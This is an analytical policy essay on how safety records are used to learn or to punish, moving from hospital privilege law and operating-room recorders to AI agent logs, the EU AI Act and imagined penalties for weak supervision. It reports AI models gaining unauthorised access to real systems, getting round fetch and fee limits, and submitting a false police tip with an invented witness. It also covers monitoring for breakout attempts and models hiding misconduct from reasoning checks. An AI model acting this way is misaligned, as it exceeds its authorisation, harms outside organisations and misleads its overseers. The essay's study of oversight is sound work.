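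The guidance left unclear how to treat records that serve several purposes. BayCare had dismissed a surgeon, Tara Loux, after she made surgical errors. She sued for discrimination and asked for the quality files of doctors who had also made errors but kept their jobs. A district judge ordered BayCare to release the files, partly because it used them for internal review as well as for reporting.

The appeals court overturned the order in May 2024, holding that the Act does not limit the privilege to documents with a single purpose. It distinguished the Charles case because Loux, unlike a Florida patient, claimed no right to the records under state law. The district judge then read the files and found them privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

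Loux's case shows a drawback of using confidential quality files for discipline. A hospital can consult the files when it decides whom to dismiss, and the dismissed doctor cannot use them to argue that the hospital treated others more leniently. But Brasher noted that Loux could still question the people who made the decisions, and that BayCare might lose the privilege for any files it cited in its own defence.

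### Can the privilege hide negligence?

Patients object that a hospital may know exactly how it harmed them and not have to tell them. The usual reply is that the privilege covers the hospital's analysis, while patients can still learn the underlying facts from other sources. Senator Ted Kennedy, who supported the Act, said it had been drafted carefully so that it would not "accidentally shield persons who have negligently or intentionally caused harm".

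A Kentucky case tested that reply. Marietta Jones fell on her way to a hospital bathroom in May 2022, with one caregiver beside her. Her illness had left her confused, and she could not remember the fall. The next day, staff found that she had broken her hip. When she sued, the trial judge noted that her medical record contained no account of where or how she had fallen.

The hospital had two documents that covered the fall, an 8-page incident report and a 40-page analysis of the causes. The trial judge ordered it to release the report and the factual parts of the analysis. In *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (Bisig, 2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that the whole analysis was privileged, including the facts, however much Jones needed it. The incident report was not privileged, because the hospital had written it to comply with state regulations that required hospitals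 to track such incidents.

Jones could get an account of her fall only because a state regulation had led the hospital to write one outside the protected system. Without that account, she would have had to rely on what the caregiver remembered and was willing to say under oath. The reply to the patients' objection therefore depends on the quality of the original record. A legislature that wants to protect analysis can answer much of the objection by first requiring a factual account that patients can see.

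Patients would still be unable to obtain some relevant evidence. If a hospital's analysts had concluded a year earlier that its patients needed two caregivers on the way to the bathroom, Jones could try to prove that other patients had fallen, but she could not obtain the analysts' conclusion. That conclusion might be her best evidence that the hospital had ignored a warning. But analysts may not write down such a conclusion if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read it.

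The Act settles this conflict in advance, so an American judge in a civil case cannot release privileged safety analysis just because a patient needs it. Canadian judges weigh each request for a cockpit recording. Hospital staff can therefore rely on the promise of confidentiality more than Canadian pilots can, though disputes over which documents it covers leave them some doubt.

### Cameras in the operating room

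An operating-room recorder could supply many of the facts that written notes omit. The best-known system, the OR Black Box, combines video and sound with data from the patient's monitors and the surgical equipment. Its inventor, the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, says its purpose is to reduce errors, not to assign blame. By July 2023, 24 hospitals in North America and Western Europe were using it, according to the American College of Surgeons.

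*Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, a case study from the Ottawa Hospital, explains that trained raters and software analyse the recordings. Grantcharov concluded early on that surgeons would accept the system only if they felt safe from repercussions. The system therefore blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes every recording within 30 days, according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in 2024.

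Deletion also protects the hospital, since a patient who sues a year later will find no video. But it limits learning, because nobody can go back to an old recording to answer a new question. European regulators, by contrast, want airlines to keep most of their flight data for two years.

#### What the recordings have shown

*Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies that used the OR Black Box. On average, surgical teams faced about one distraction a minute, such as an alarm or an opening door. Three of the studies counted errors, averaging 0.15 a minute, or about 18 in a two-hour operation. *The OR black box in urology* cites a median of 20 errors per operation from the system's first year. The reviewed studies defined errors and distractions differently and their results varied widely, so their averages are rough.

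Researchers studying 131 keyhole operations compared recordings with written records of injuries from the needle that surgeons insert blindly to inflate the abdomen. They concluded that the written records underreported these injuries, which gives a patient like Jones a reason to want the video as well as the notes. The recordings also captured near misses, which the team could discuss before anyone was hurt.

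There is less evidence that recorders make surgery safer. A study of 4,581 operations found that patients did better when teams followed the safety checklist more closely, but careful teams may both follow checklists and operate well. The finding also doesn't show whether being recorded made a difference. Grantcharov co-authored 13 of the 17 studies. Some staff and patients refused to take part, and if the surgeons who refused were those who most feared scrutiny, the error rates would be too low.

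#### Staff who unplugged the cameras

Many doctors and nurses boycotted the recorders, according to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*. At one hospital, people turned cameras the wrong way or unplugged them. Some surgeons and other staff refused to work in rooms with recorders.

Blurring did not remove the fear, partly because staff can still be identified from the operating schedule, as a flight crew can from an airline's roster. Duke University Hospital has recorders in seven operating rooms, and Christopher Mantyh, a senior clinician there, described a sense that "Big Brother is watching". The resistance resembles that of the New Zealand pilots who disabled their voice recorders, except that those pilots had seen prosecutors use a recording. Some hospital staff may have objected to surveillance itself, regardless of any promises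 about punishment.

#### Would a recording be privileged?

The Act's definition of protected material covers "any data" that a hospital assembles for a patient safety organisation and reports to it. A hospital that made recordings only for that purpose, and kept them in its protected system, could argue that they are protected. A patient's lawyer could reply that a video of an operation is an original record of the patient's care, like the surgeon's notes, and the Act excludes original records.

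The hospital's argument would be weaker if a state required operating-room recording, because under the 2016 guidance a record that the law requires is not privileged. A mandate meant to produce more recordings could therefore also make them obtainable in lawsuits, which would give staff more reason to turn the cameras to the wall.

### The trail behind the medical record

US privacy rules require hospitals to log activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. This logging is automatic, and clinicians cannot easily avoid it. The audit trail can show who opened a patient's electronic medical record, who changed an entry and when.

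Lawyers use audit trails to check whether a note was written when it appears to have been. Suppose the gallbladder surgeon's note says that he identified the duct before clipping it. The trail might show that he added this sentence two days later, after a scan had revealed the injury. It would not show whether he was honestly completing a hurried note or preparing a defence.

The Act gives this trail little protection because a hospital's software creates it in the ordinary course of care, separately from any safety analysis. Sending a copy to a patient safety organisation does not make the trail privileged.

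Clinicians who know about the trail have a reason to write notes promptly and not to alter them dishonestly. They may also fill their notes with safe standard phrases, or hesitate to correct a real mistake because a late change can look suspicious. Counting late changes would not distinguish these effects. Researchers could learn more by comparing notes with operating-room recordings, as in the needle study, before and after a hospital told its surgeons that lawyers could obtain the trail.

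## What AI agent logs are used for today

An agent log is much like the audit trail behind a medical record. A hospital usually holds its whole audit trail, but several companies may each hold part of an agent's log.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to shortlist job applicants. A software firm built the agent on a model from an AI developer, and the agent checks qualifications in another company's database. One week the agent rejects every applicant with a foreign degree.

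### Who holds the log

The database company's records show that its lookup failed for foreign universities. The software firm's log shows that the agent treated each failure as "no degree". The AI developer may still have its model's input and output text. The employer's log shows that a recruiter approved the entire list of rejections in 40 seconds. An investigator who saw only the employer's log might blame the recruiter and never learn that the database lookup had failed.

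This split also affects how far an outsider can trust the record. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to govern AI systems while they are running. Fifteen can already be done with commercial technology, but only if the deploying firm cooperates. An uncooperative firm could, for example, lie about which model it is using.

Ansari discusses a proposal for companies that rent out computing power to keep records too. Investigators could then compare the deploying firm's log with a copy the firm cannot edit. However, the computing company would have to monitor individual queries, which intrudes on users' privacy. It would also have no record of firms that run downloadable models on their own machines.

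### What firms do with the log

Engineers use agent logs for debugging. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a firm should record in case someone attacks its agent. They point out that a run can fail because a tool broke, or because the agent chose the wrong tool, gave the right tool the wrong input, or took sensible steps in a bad order. Only a detailed log shows which of these happened. They recommend storing everything the agent could read during the run, since a malicious instruction may disappear afterwards.

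Security teams use logs while an agent is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also searches old logs for incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

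A manager could use the same log to supervise staff, for instance by comparing how long each recruiter takes to approve a list. Firms have little reason to publicise this practice, so it is hard to say how common it is.

Logs can also be used as evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the freedom a firm designed its agent to have and the freedom the agent has in practice. For example, the firm's policy may state that a recruiter reviews every rejection, while the log shows that recruiters routinely approve 200 at once. A designer could respond by replacing the "approve all" button, and a manager could use the log to discipline the recruiter. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use it to argue that nobody really reviewed the decision.

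The different uses call for different records. An engineer who wants to reproduce a fault needs as much detail as possible, while a court mainly needs to know that nobody has altered the log. That may be hard to establish if an attacker has taken control of the agent, which could then tamper with its own log. Keeping everything conflicts with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires firms to hold no more personal data than they need.

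### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" systems. It has no separate category for agents, so whether the requirement applies depends on what the agent is for. The high-risk category includes sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, and regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that shortlists job applicants would count as high-risk. An agent that writes software or answers questions about deliveries normally would not, even if it could do a lot of damage.

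In the Act's terms, the software firm in the example is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer". Their duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed most of these duties, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain.

| Duty for an Annex III system | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system to log events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
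| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

For Annex I systems, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

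The duty to report incidents is therefore already in force, before the duty to keep the logs that would explain them. It is unclear how much has to be reported yet, because Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements.

Even when the logging duties apply, firms will have a lot of freedom in how they meet them, because the articles do not specify how to record tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks that one agent passes to another. Two firms could both comply while one kept a far more useful log. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough, because an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory a little at a time, and the firm may have deleted the early logs before it notices.

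A provider or deployer that breaches its logging or oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whatever their customers use the models for. The code of practice for these developers acknowledges that nobody can reconstruct an incident entirely after the event, so developers have to decide in advance what to record.

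### Can the record be used against the people in it?

The AI Act has no equivalent to the FAA's promise not to use flight data in enforcement, or to the American privilege for hospitals' safety analysis. A regulator can ask the provider for the logs it controls, and the Act does not stop the regulator from basing a fine on them. Regulators must keep what they receive confidential, which protects trade secrets and limits what the public sees but does not restrict enforcement.

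The Act offers firms some leniency by requiring authorities, when they set a fine, to consider whether the firm reported the breach itself, how well it cooperated and what it did to limit the harm. As in the earlier example, self-reporting can lower the fine, but the Act does not fix the size of the reduction, so a firm deciding whether to report cannot work out how much it would save.

The EU's whistleblower law protects employees from retaliation when they report their firm's breaches of the AI Act. It would protect an engineer who told the regulator that the software firm had disabled its logging, but not the recruiter who approved the rejections in 40 seconds. The AI Act does not forbid the employer to discipline the recruiter based on the log, though national employment law and the GDPR may limit what the employer can do with it.

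The Act also requires incident reports to go to bodies with enforcement powers. Providers normally report to the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine developers of general-purpose models. James Reason thought the people who collect safety reports should have no power to punish, and American pilots can report to NASA for that reason.

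### Proposals to borrow from aviation

Some researchers want AI regulators to copy aviation's approach. The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has proposed separating AI incident reporting from liability. A law could do this by sending reports to a body that cannot issue fines, barring courts from admitting the reports as evidence, or stopping authorities from acting on honest mistakes that they learn about only from a report. The last two would still let an injured person sue on other evidence, such as the original log.

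Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation regulation, No 376/2014, as proof that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73. They warn that companies will report too little if they fear exposing valuable secrets, as countries have under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The comparison has a weak point, because the aviation regulation mainly protects individuals, such as the captain who reports a hard landing, while Article 73 places its reporting duty on companies. Copying the aviation rules would make it safer for an engineer to tell a manager about a fault, but the company would still have to decide whether to tell a regulator that could fine it.

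Article 73 also covers much less than the aviation rules. Airlines must report many events that could have caused harm but didn't, while an AI provider must report only after a listed harm occurs, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If an attacker takes over an agent and the firm stops the attack before any listed harm occurs, the firm has nothing to report under Article 73, although other firms could learn a great deal from the incident.

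Removing names would also be harder. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a description of what a model did may be enough to identify its developer. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing written accounts with broad categories that each contain several reports. But a category such as "agent rejected valid applications" would leave out the failed database lookup, which another firm would need to know about.

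*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, recommended a system for reporting harm from AI and protections for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. Under its proposal, reporting would be closer to enforcement than it is in aviation, because regulators would use their existing powers to deal with the risks that reports uncover.

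### How Anthropic found a false police tip in its logs

In October 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its own logs contained. The company had begun the search behind it in July by reviewing transcripts, its records of what a model read, wrote and did during a task.

The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet.

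The scan had missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In them it found a fourth case, from January. A firm that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum period under the AI Act, could have lost the evidence by then.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

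Anthropic next looked for less serious cases. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
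- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on which pages the model could fetch.

Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam and never passed it on to investigators.

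#### What the log made it possible to learn

The transcript showed where the instructions had failed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length, reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Nobody had told it not to submit forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so it may have been following its instructions closely. Without the transcript, the police would have had an anonymous false tip and no reason to connect it with an AI company.

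The log is less clear about why the model invented a witness. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

Engineers can investigate such a question in a way that accident investigators cannot. An airline cannot put a captain back on the same approach with one detail changed, but Anthropic did something close to this with one of its cybersecurity cases. It edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic published that transcript for other researchers to study.

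Anthropic also used what it had learned to make changes. It moved some tests offline, began moving its internal agents to more tightly controlled systems, and built software to block the behaviour it had found. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the new monitoring worked reliably. When Anthropic tested the blocking software, it stopped every case in the report, but this was a fairly easy test because the company already knew about those cases when it built the software.

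#### What Anthropic risked by publishing

According to Bot Mutiny, the police responded by telling a local television station, 6abc, that it was "unacceptable" for Anthropic to have taken two months to find the tip and tell the city. The delay was longer than two months. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October, according to TechCrunch and the BBC, or on 8 October, after finishing its technical review, according to a note in Anthropic's report.

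Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had read the transcript, which had existed since July. Similarly, the Manchester airliner's load report sat in its computer for four days while the aircraft kept flying. Anthropic could have shortened the delay by reading its logs sooner. It could also have avoided the complaint by never looking for the tip, since Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them.

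Publishing also carried legal risks. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had run commands on a university's server and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The organisations affected might sue, or a prosecutor might investigate, and the company's own report would give either a starting point.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but said they showed the need for credible third-party checks.

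Anthropic may have had less choice about making the police tip public than the other cases, because it could not keep the matter quiet once it had told the police. The department issued its own press release on the day the report came out. For the other cases, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It named none of the organisations, partly at their request, except for a link-shortening service whose operator had contacted the company.

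Google handled a similar case differently. In a security test in May, its Gemini model guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge. Google said the model had stopped each time. A developer that holds the only log can often choose either approach, and Anthropic's choice led a police department to rebuke it publicly.

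Anthropic disclosed a good deal without legal protection, but it also had something to gain, such as a reputation for candour while governments were deciding how strictly to regulate its industry. The episode therefore can't establish whether firms would disclose more if the law protected them.

#### What no outsider could check

Anthropic investigated its own products and wrote the report. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. Readers cannot tell whether Claude submits an improper form once in 100 runs or once in a million. If Anthropic publishes fewer cases next year, they will not know whether its models have improved or its staff have searched less.

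Outsiders also cannot confirm that the impact was "minimal", as the company put it, because most of the affected organisations are anonymous. They have to trust that the search was thorough. The first scan missed a serious case, and in the later scan Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that that scan's first pass had set aside.

The police tip is easier to check because someone else had a copy. After Anthropic got in touch, the department found the tip in the website's records and could confirm its date and what had happened to it.

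Outsiders know even more about an incident that happened during a government body's test. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, with internet access deliberately switched on, when the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside a second independent report from the institute. The public therefore knows that the model took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's report on the police tip gives no comparable figure.

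## If agent logs were used to punish poor supervision

Suppose a regulator, or an industry body that can fine its members, used agent logs to penalise firms whose staff did not supervise their agents. No published study appears to have measured how AI operators respond to such penalties, so predictions have to rest on the experience of airlines, trucking firms and hospitals, and on research into related kinds of records.

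The nearest direct evidence is a survey about the effects of record-keeping. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes" to information so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. For example, some staff had become more careful with customers' details. The survey did not ask about agent logs or penalties, so it cannot show how much more evasion a fine would cause.

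Public lists of failures cannot fill the gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 336 public records of agent failures and warns that the patterns in them largely reflect how each incident was disclosed. Such a list would grow more slowly if fines made firms more secretive or if agents became safer, so slower growth alone would not show which had happened.

### A hypothetical case: 200 approvals in an hour

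In a hypothetical case, an online retailer uses an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent must ask permission before it changes anything, and one reviewer answers its requests. In a single hour the reviewer approves 200 requests, an average of one every 18 seconds. After one of these approvals, for a request labelled "remove duplicates", the agent deletes the purchase records of 4,000 customers who were not duplicates. Some of them can no longer prove that their goods are under warranty.

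An investigator could see the request, the quick approval and the deletion in the kind of log that *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes. The log might still omit two important facts: the approval screen did not show how many records the step would delete, and the reviewer had told a manager that morning that the queue was too long to read properly.

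### What the firm might do

The retailer could log fewer fields. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the developer responsible for building an agent's logging system and the firm that deploys the agent responsible for configuring it, so the retailer would have some control over what the log contains. The retailer might record that someone approved each request but not when. An outsider would then see 200 approvals on a Tuesday but couldn't tell that they took only an hour.

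The human cases give this prediction moderate support. US airlines threatened to leave voluntary flight data programmes unless they got protection, and under Arlen's theory, heavier penalties can lead firms to monitor less. But none of the cases shows a firm quietly removing measurements after a fine. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 16% of respondents said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to record. Such organisations might drop optional fields first, and the EU's AI Act leaves most fields optional.

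Keeping logs for the minimum time would be even easier, because the retailer could set its system to delete everything on the first day the law allowed. It might not need to change a setting, because AI interaction logs may already sit on systems with short default retention periods, according to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*. Operating-room recordings are deleted after 30 days, which supports this prediction fairly well, although the system's makers chose that limit openly, to win surgeons' cooperation.

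American law limits this. Once a firm reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant records, and K&L Gates' *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) advises firms to suspend automatic deletion or even turn logging on where necessary. But if the retailer first heard about the deletion from a customer whose toaster broke eight months later, the log might already be gone. A firm may also have an innocent reason for keeping logs only briefly, such as privacy or the cost of storage. A regulator would have better grounds for suspicion if many firms shortened their retention periods just after the first fines.

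Work could also move to tools that keep no log, such as a downloadable model that an employee runs on an office computer. The number of logged actions would then fall even though the firm did as much work as before. Truck drivers who logged in under other people's names and surgeons who refused to operate in rooms with recorders did something similar. These cases support the prediction better for individual workers than for firms. An agent that runs a retailer's whole database is harder to hide than one employee's use of an unlogged tool.

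### What reviewers might do

If the regulator penalised approvals that took less than 30 seconds, a reviewer could leave each request open for 31 seconds while answering email. If it also required a written reason for each approval, the reviewer could have a language model write the reasons. The log would then show slow, well-explained approvals by a reviewer who might not have read the requests. Signs of this would be approval times bunched just above the limit and an unchanged refusal rate.

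Strong evidence supports the general prediction that people adapt to whatever a record measures. After the logging mandate, drivers at small trucking firms kept to their hours but drove less safely. Shanghai Airlines' crews filed hundreds of reports about events they only suspected, because staying silent had become risky. Chappidi and colleagues describe office workers who tap their cards to satisfy an attendance rule and then go home, a practice called "coffee badging". Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns of the same problem with agents, since a firm can complete a checklist without changing who is able to intervene.

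In the hypothetical case, supervisors were approving the agent's work without really checking it even before anyone faced a penalty. A fine based on approval times might make those times look better without improving the checks.

Reviewers might also stop writing down their doubts. This prediction has the best support, because Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many reports after a prosecution, and Shanghai's crews said as little as possible in interviews that could lead to punishment.

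Cybersecurity is a closer parallel. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others about what firms do after a cyberattack. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Many said that court rulings had made them less confident of keeping such reports out of lawsuits. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

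Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators proposed nine improvements, the client made only three, and attackers later used a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, the recommendations would be written proof that the client had known about it. Several investigators thought that, without a report, the client's own staff had a harder time understanding how the attackers got in.

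Interviews like these cannot show how common a practice is, and the reports they describe were written after an attack, whereas a reviewer would record a doubt before any harm occurred. But the risk is the same, since a written warning can later prove that somebody knew about the problem. The practice also seems to have continued. Undated advice in Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* tells firms to be "strategic about the form and content of incident reports", and Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes growing legal challenges to keeping such reports confidential.

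A reviewer who typed "I can't read these properly" into the retailer's log would create evidence against themselves and the firm. They might phone the manager instead, or say nothing. Losing such reports from the log would matter even though the agent's own actions are logged automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

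### Where the analogy weakens

Some features of agent logs make evasion harder than it was for pilots and truckers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that developers can design agents to record everything they do in detail. Outsiders may also have copies. According to Ansari, Google's cloud platform keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of what the model's developer does with its own copies.

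If the retailer's agent ran on that platform, Google's copy might show roughly how long the retailer took to answer each request, but it probably would not show who answered or what was on the screen. Outside copies are therefore more useful for exposing a falsified record of the agent's actions than a falsified record of supervision.

Engineers could also rerun the agent with one detail changed, as Anthropic did, to learn why it mistook 4,000 people for duplicates, but this would not explain why the reviewer approved the deletion.

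Other differences from aviation would make the problem worse. Firms choose much of what an agent log contains. Pilots' unions bargained for gatekeepers and deletion dates, and could pull their members out of a reporting programme if an airline broke the agreement. The people who approve agents' actions have no comparable union to bargain over logs, and some may be temporary staff. They are unlikely to withdraw together, as American Airlines' pilots did, and more likely to stop speaking up one by one, which a regulator would find harder to notice.

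The fault often lies with the firm. The retailer decided how many requests one person should handle and what the approval screen would show, but the log records only the 18 seconds the reviewer spent. There may also be limits to what any reviewer can do. Kolt quotes three legal scholars on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people monitor systems designed to outperform them. Penalizing a reviewer for missing an error is unlikely to help if a careful person with enough time would have missed it too.

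Pilots are also on board when they make a mistake, which gives them a strong reason of their own to be careful. This is partly why airlines could relax their penalties without much apparent effect on safety. A reviewer who approves a bad deletion is in no physical danger, so reviewers may need the threat of a penalty more than pilots did.

The agent may adapt as well, since penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to leave misconduct out.

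### The case for penalties

Careful supervision costs money. If a proper check takes two minutes, 200 checks take six hours and 40 minutes, and the retailer would need seven reviewers to finish them in an hour. A competitor that kept one reviewer would save six people's wages. If firms could ignore a minimum standard without consequences, those that met it would be at a disadvantage, and some would probably stop meeting it.

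Serious hours violations in trucking fell by more than half under strict enforcement, which supports this argument. Kolt argues more generally that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. Penalties would have to fall on people or firms, because an AI agent does not by default value money or freedom.

An industry body could enforce a standard only against its own members. A firm that wanted to keep one reviewer on the queue could decline to join, so a voluntary scheme would have the least effect on the firms that most needed it.

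The customers also have a claim to the evidence. They never agreed to let an agent handle their records, and they may need the log to prove they had a warranty. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people who need to question an action should have access to such logs. It adds that a complaints process can exclude these people if it requires technical expertise or access to the firm's internal systems.

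In the United States, people who sue can already get some of this evidence. Courts treat prompts, outputs and usage logs like any other electronic records, according to Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026). A law barring everyone from using agent logs against the firm would take an existing right away from customers who sue.

Without access to logs, a regulator might never hear about the deletion. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues explain that this definition covers deaths and injuries from certain causes, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Lost purchase records would not count. There is also no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, such as a wrongful deletion that someone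 reversed from a backup in time.

### Rules that could serve both uses

A regulator that wants honest logs has to punish a missing or false log more severely than anything an honest log would reveal. Otherwise the retailer might do better without an honest log, like the firm in the earlier numerical example or a truck driver far over the hours limit.

This rule needs a way to catch missing entries, such as comparing a sample of logs with copies held by cloud companies. It would also punish some innocent firms, because a software crash or an attacker could cause a gap in a log. Cautious firms might respond by recording everything, including customers' private data and every pause a reviewer takes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* rejects the assumption that logging as much as possible is always desirable. A short list of required fields would reduce the problem, but it would lose whatever the list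 left out.

Regulators could also copy the FAA and use trends to decide where to inspect, while requiring independent evidence for a penalty. The retailer would report its typical approval time, how often reviewers refused a request and how many actions it later had to reverse. If the typical time were 18 seconds, the regulator would send an inspector, who could look at staff rotas and customer complaints, or put an obviously dangerous test request into the queue to see whether anyone stopped it.

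The drawback is that some bad supervision would go unpunished because the log is the only evidence of it. Reviewers would also read more carefully while an inspector was in the building. Unannounced test requests would help with that, but they would take some of the time reviewers need for real requests.

A lower penalty for prompt self-reporting would give firms a reason to reveal what they find, especially if the law fixed the reduction in advance, which the AI Act does not do. But it would weaken deterrence in cases like the retailer's, where customers would have noticed the missing warranties anyway. The reduction makes more sense for problems that no outsider would have discovered, such as the deletion reversed from a backup.

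Another option is a law that protects individual reviewers but not the firm. The firm could not discipline a reviewer for an honest mistake or for putting a doubt in writing, but it could for recklessness or a false entry. This suits workplaces where the firm sets the pace of work, and it would give reviewers some of the protections that pilots obtained through their unions.

Employers would have to give up a use of records that many of them value. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. The rule would also protect some lazy reviewers, because it is hard to tell carelessness from the effects of an impossible workload. And a firm that could still be fined would want to keep its reviewers' doubts out of the log. It could not dismiss reviewers for writing them down, but a manager could hint that they should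 make complaints about the queue by telephone instead.

Protecting the analysis while leaving the log open would address that problem more directly. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. Investigations would be confidential whether or not a lawyer ran them, so firms would no longer need to avoid written reports. In return, firms would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. In the retailer's case, the log of requests and approvals would be open, while the retailer's study of why the reviewer missed the deletion would be protected.

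The drawbacks would be the same as in American hospitals. Customers could not use the analysts' earlier warnings about the approval screen as evidence, and lawyers would argue over which records were protected. The open log would have to be good enough to use without the protected records.

An organisation separate from the enforcer could hold reviewers' explanations and firms' analyses, as NASA holds pilots' reports. Ansari draws a similar lesson from aviation, where companies may suppress incident reports and regulators may politicise them if operators, regulators and investigators are not separate institutions. An organisation that received reports from 50 firms could warn them all about approval screens that hide how many records would be affected.

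Someone would have to pay for it, and a single body holding so many firms' secrets would attract thieves. Pustozerova and colleagues describe subtler risks. An attacker could cause an incident at another company to force confidential details into a report. Someone could also submit carefully designed false reports and compare them with the published statistics to infer what a competitor had reported.

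### The 200 approvals under different rules

Under **full punitive use**, anyone with legal access to the log may use it for any purpose. Customers obtain it, prove what happened and win compensation. The regulator fines the retailer for poor supervision, and the retailer dismisses the reviewer to show that it has acted.

Before leaving, the reviewer says only that they followed the procedure. The retailer's lawyer asks the engineers not to write a report. If the fine is large enough, the retailer hires more reviewers, which is what the regulator wanted. If the fine is less than the extra reviewers' wages, the retailer might disable the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds instead. The next log then looks much better, even though the screen still doesn't show how many records a step will delete.

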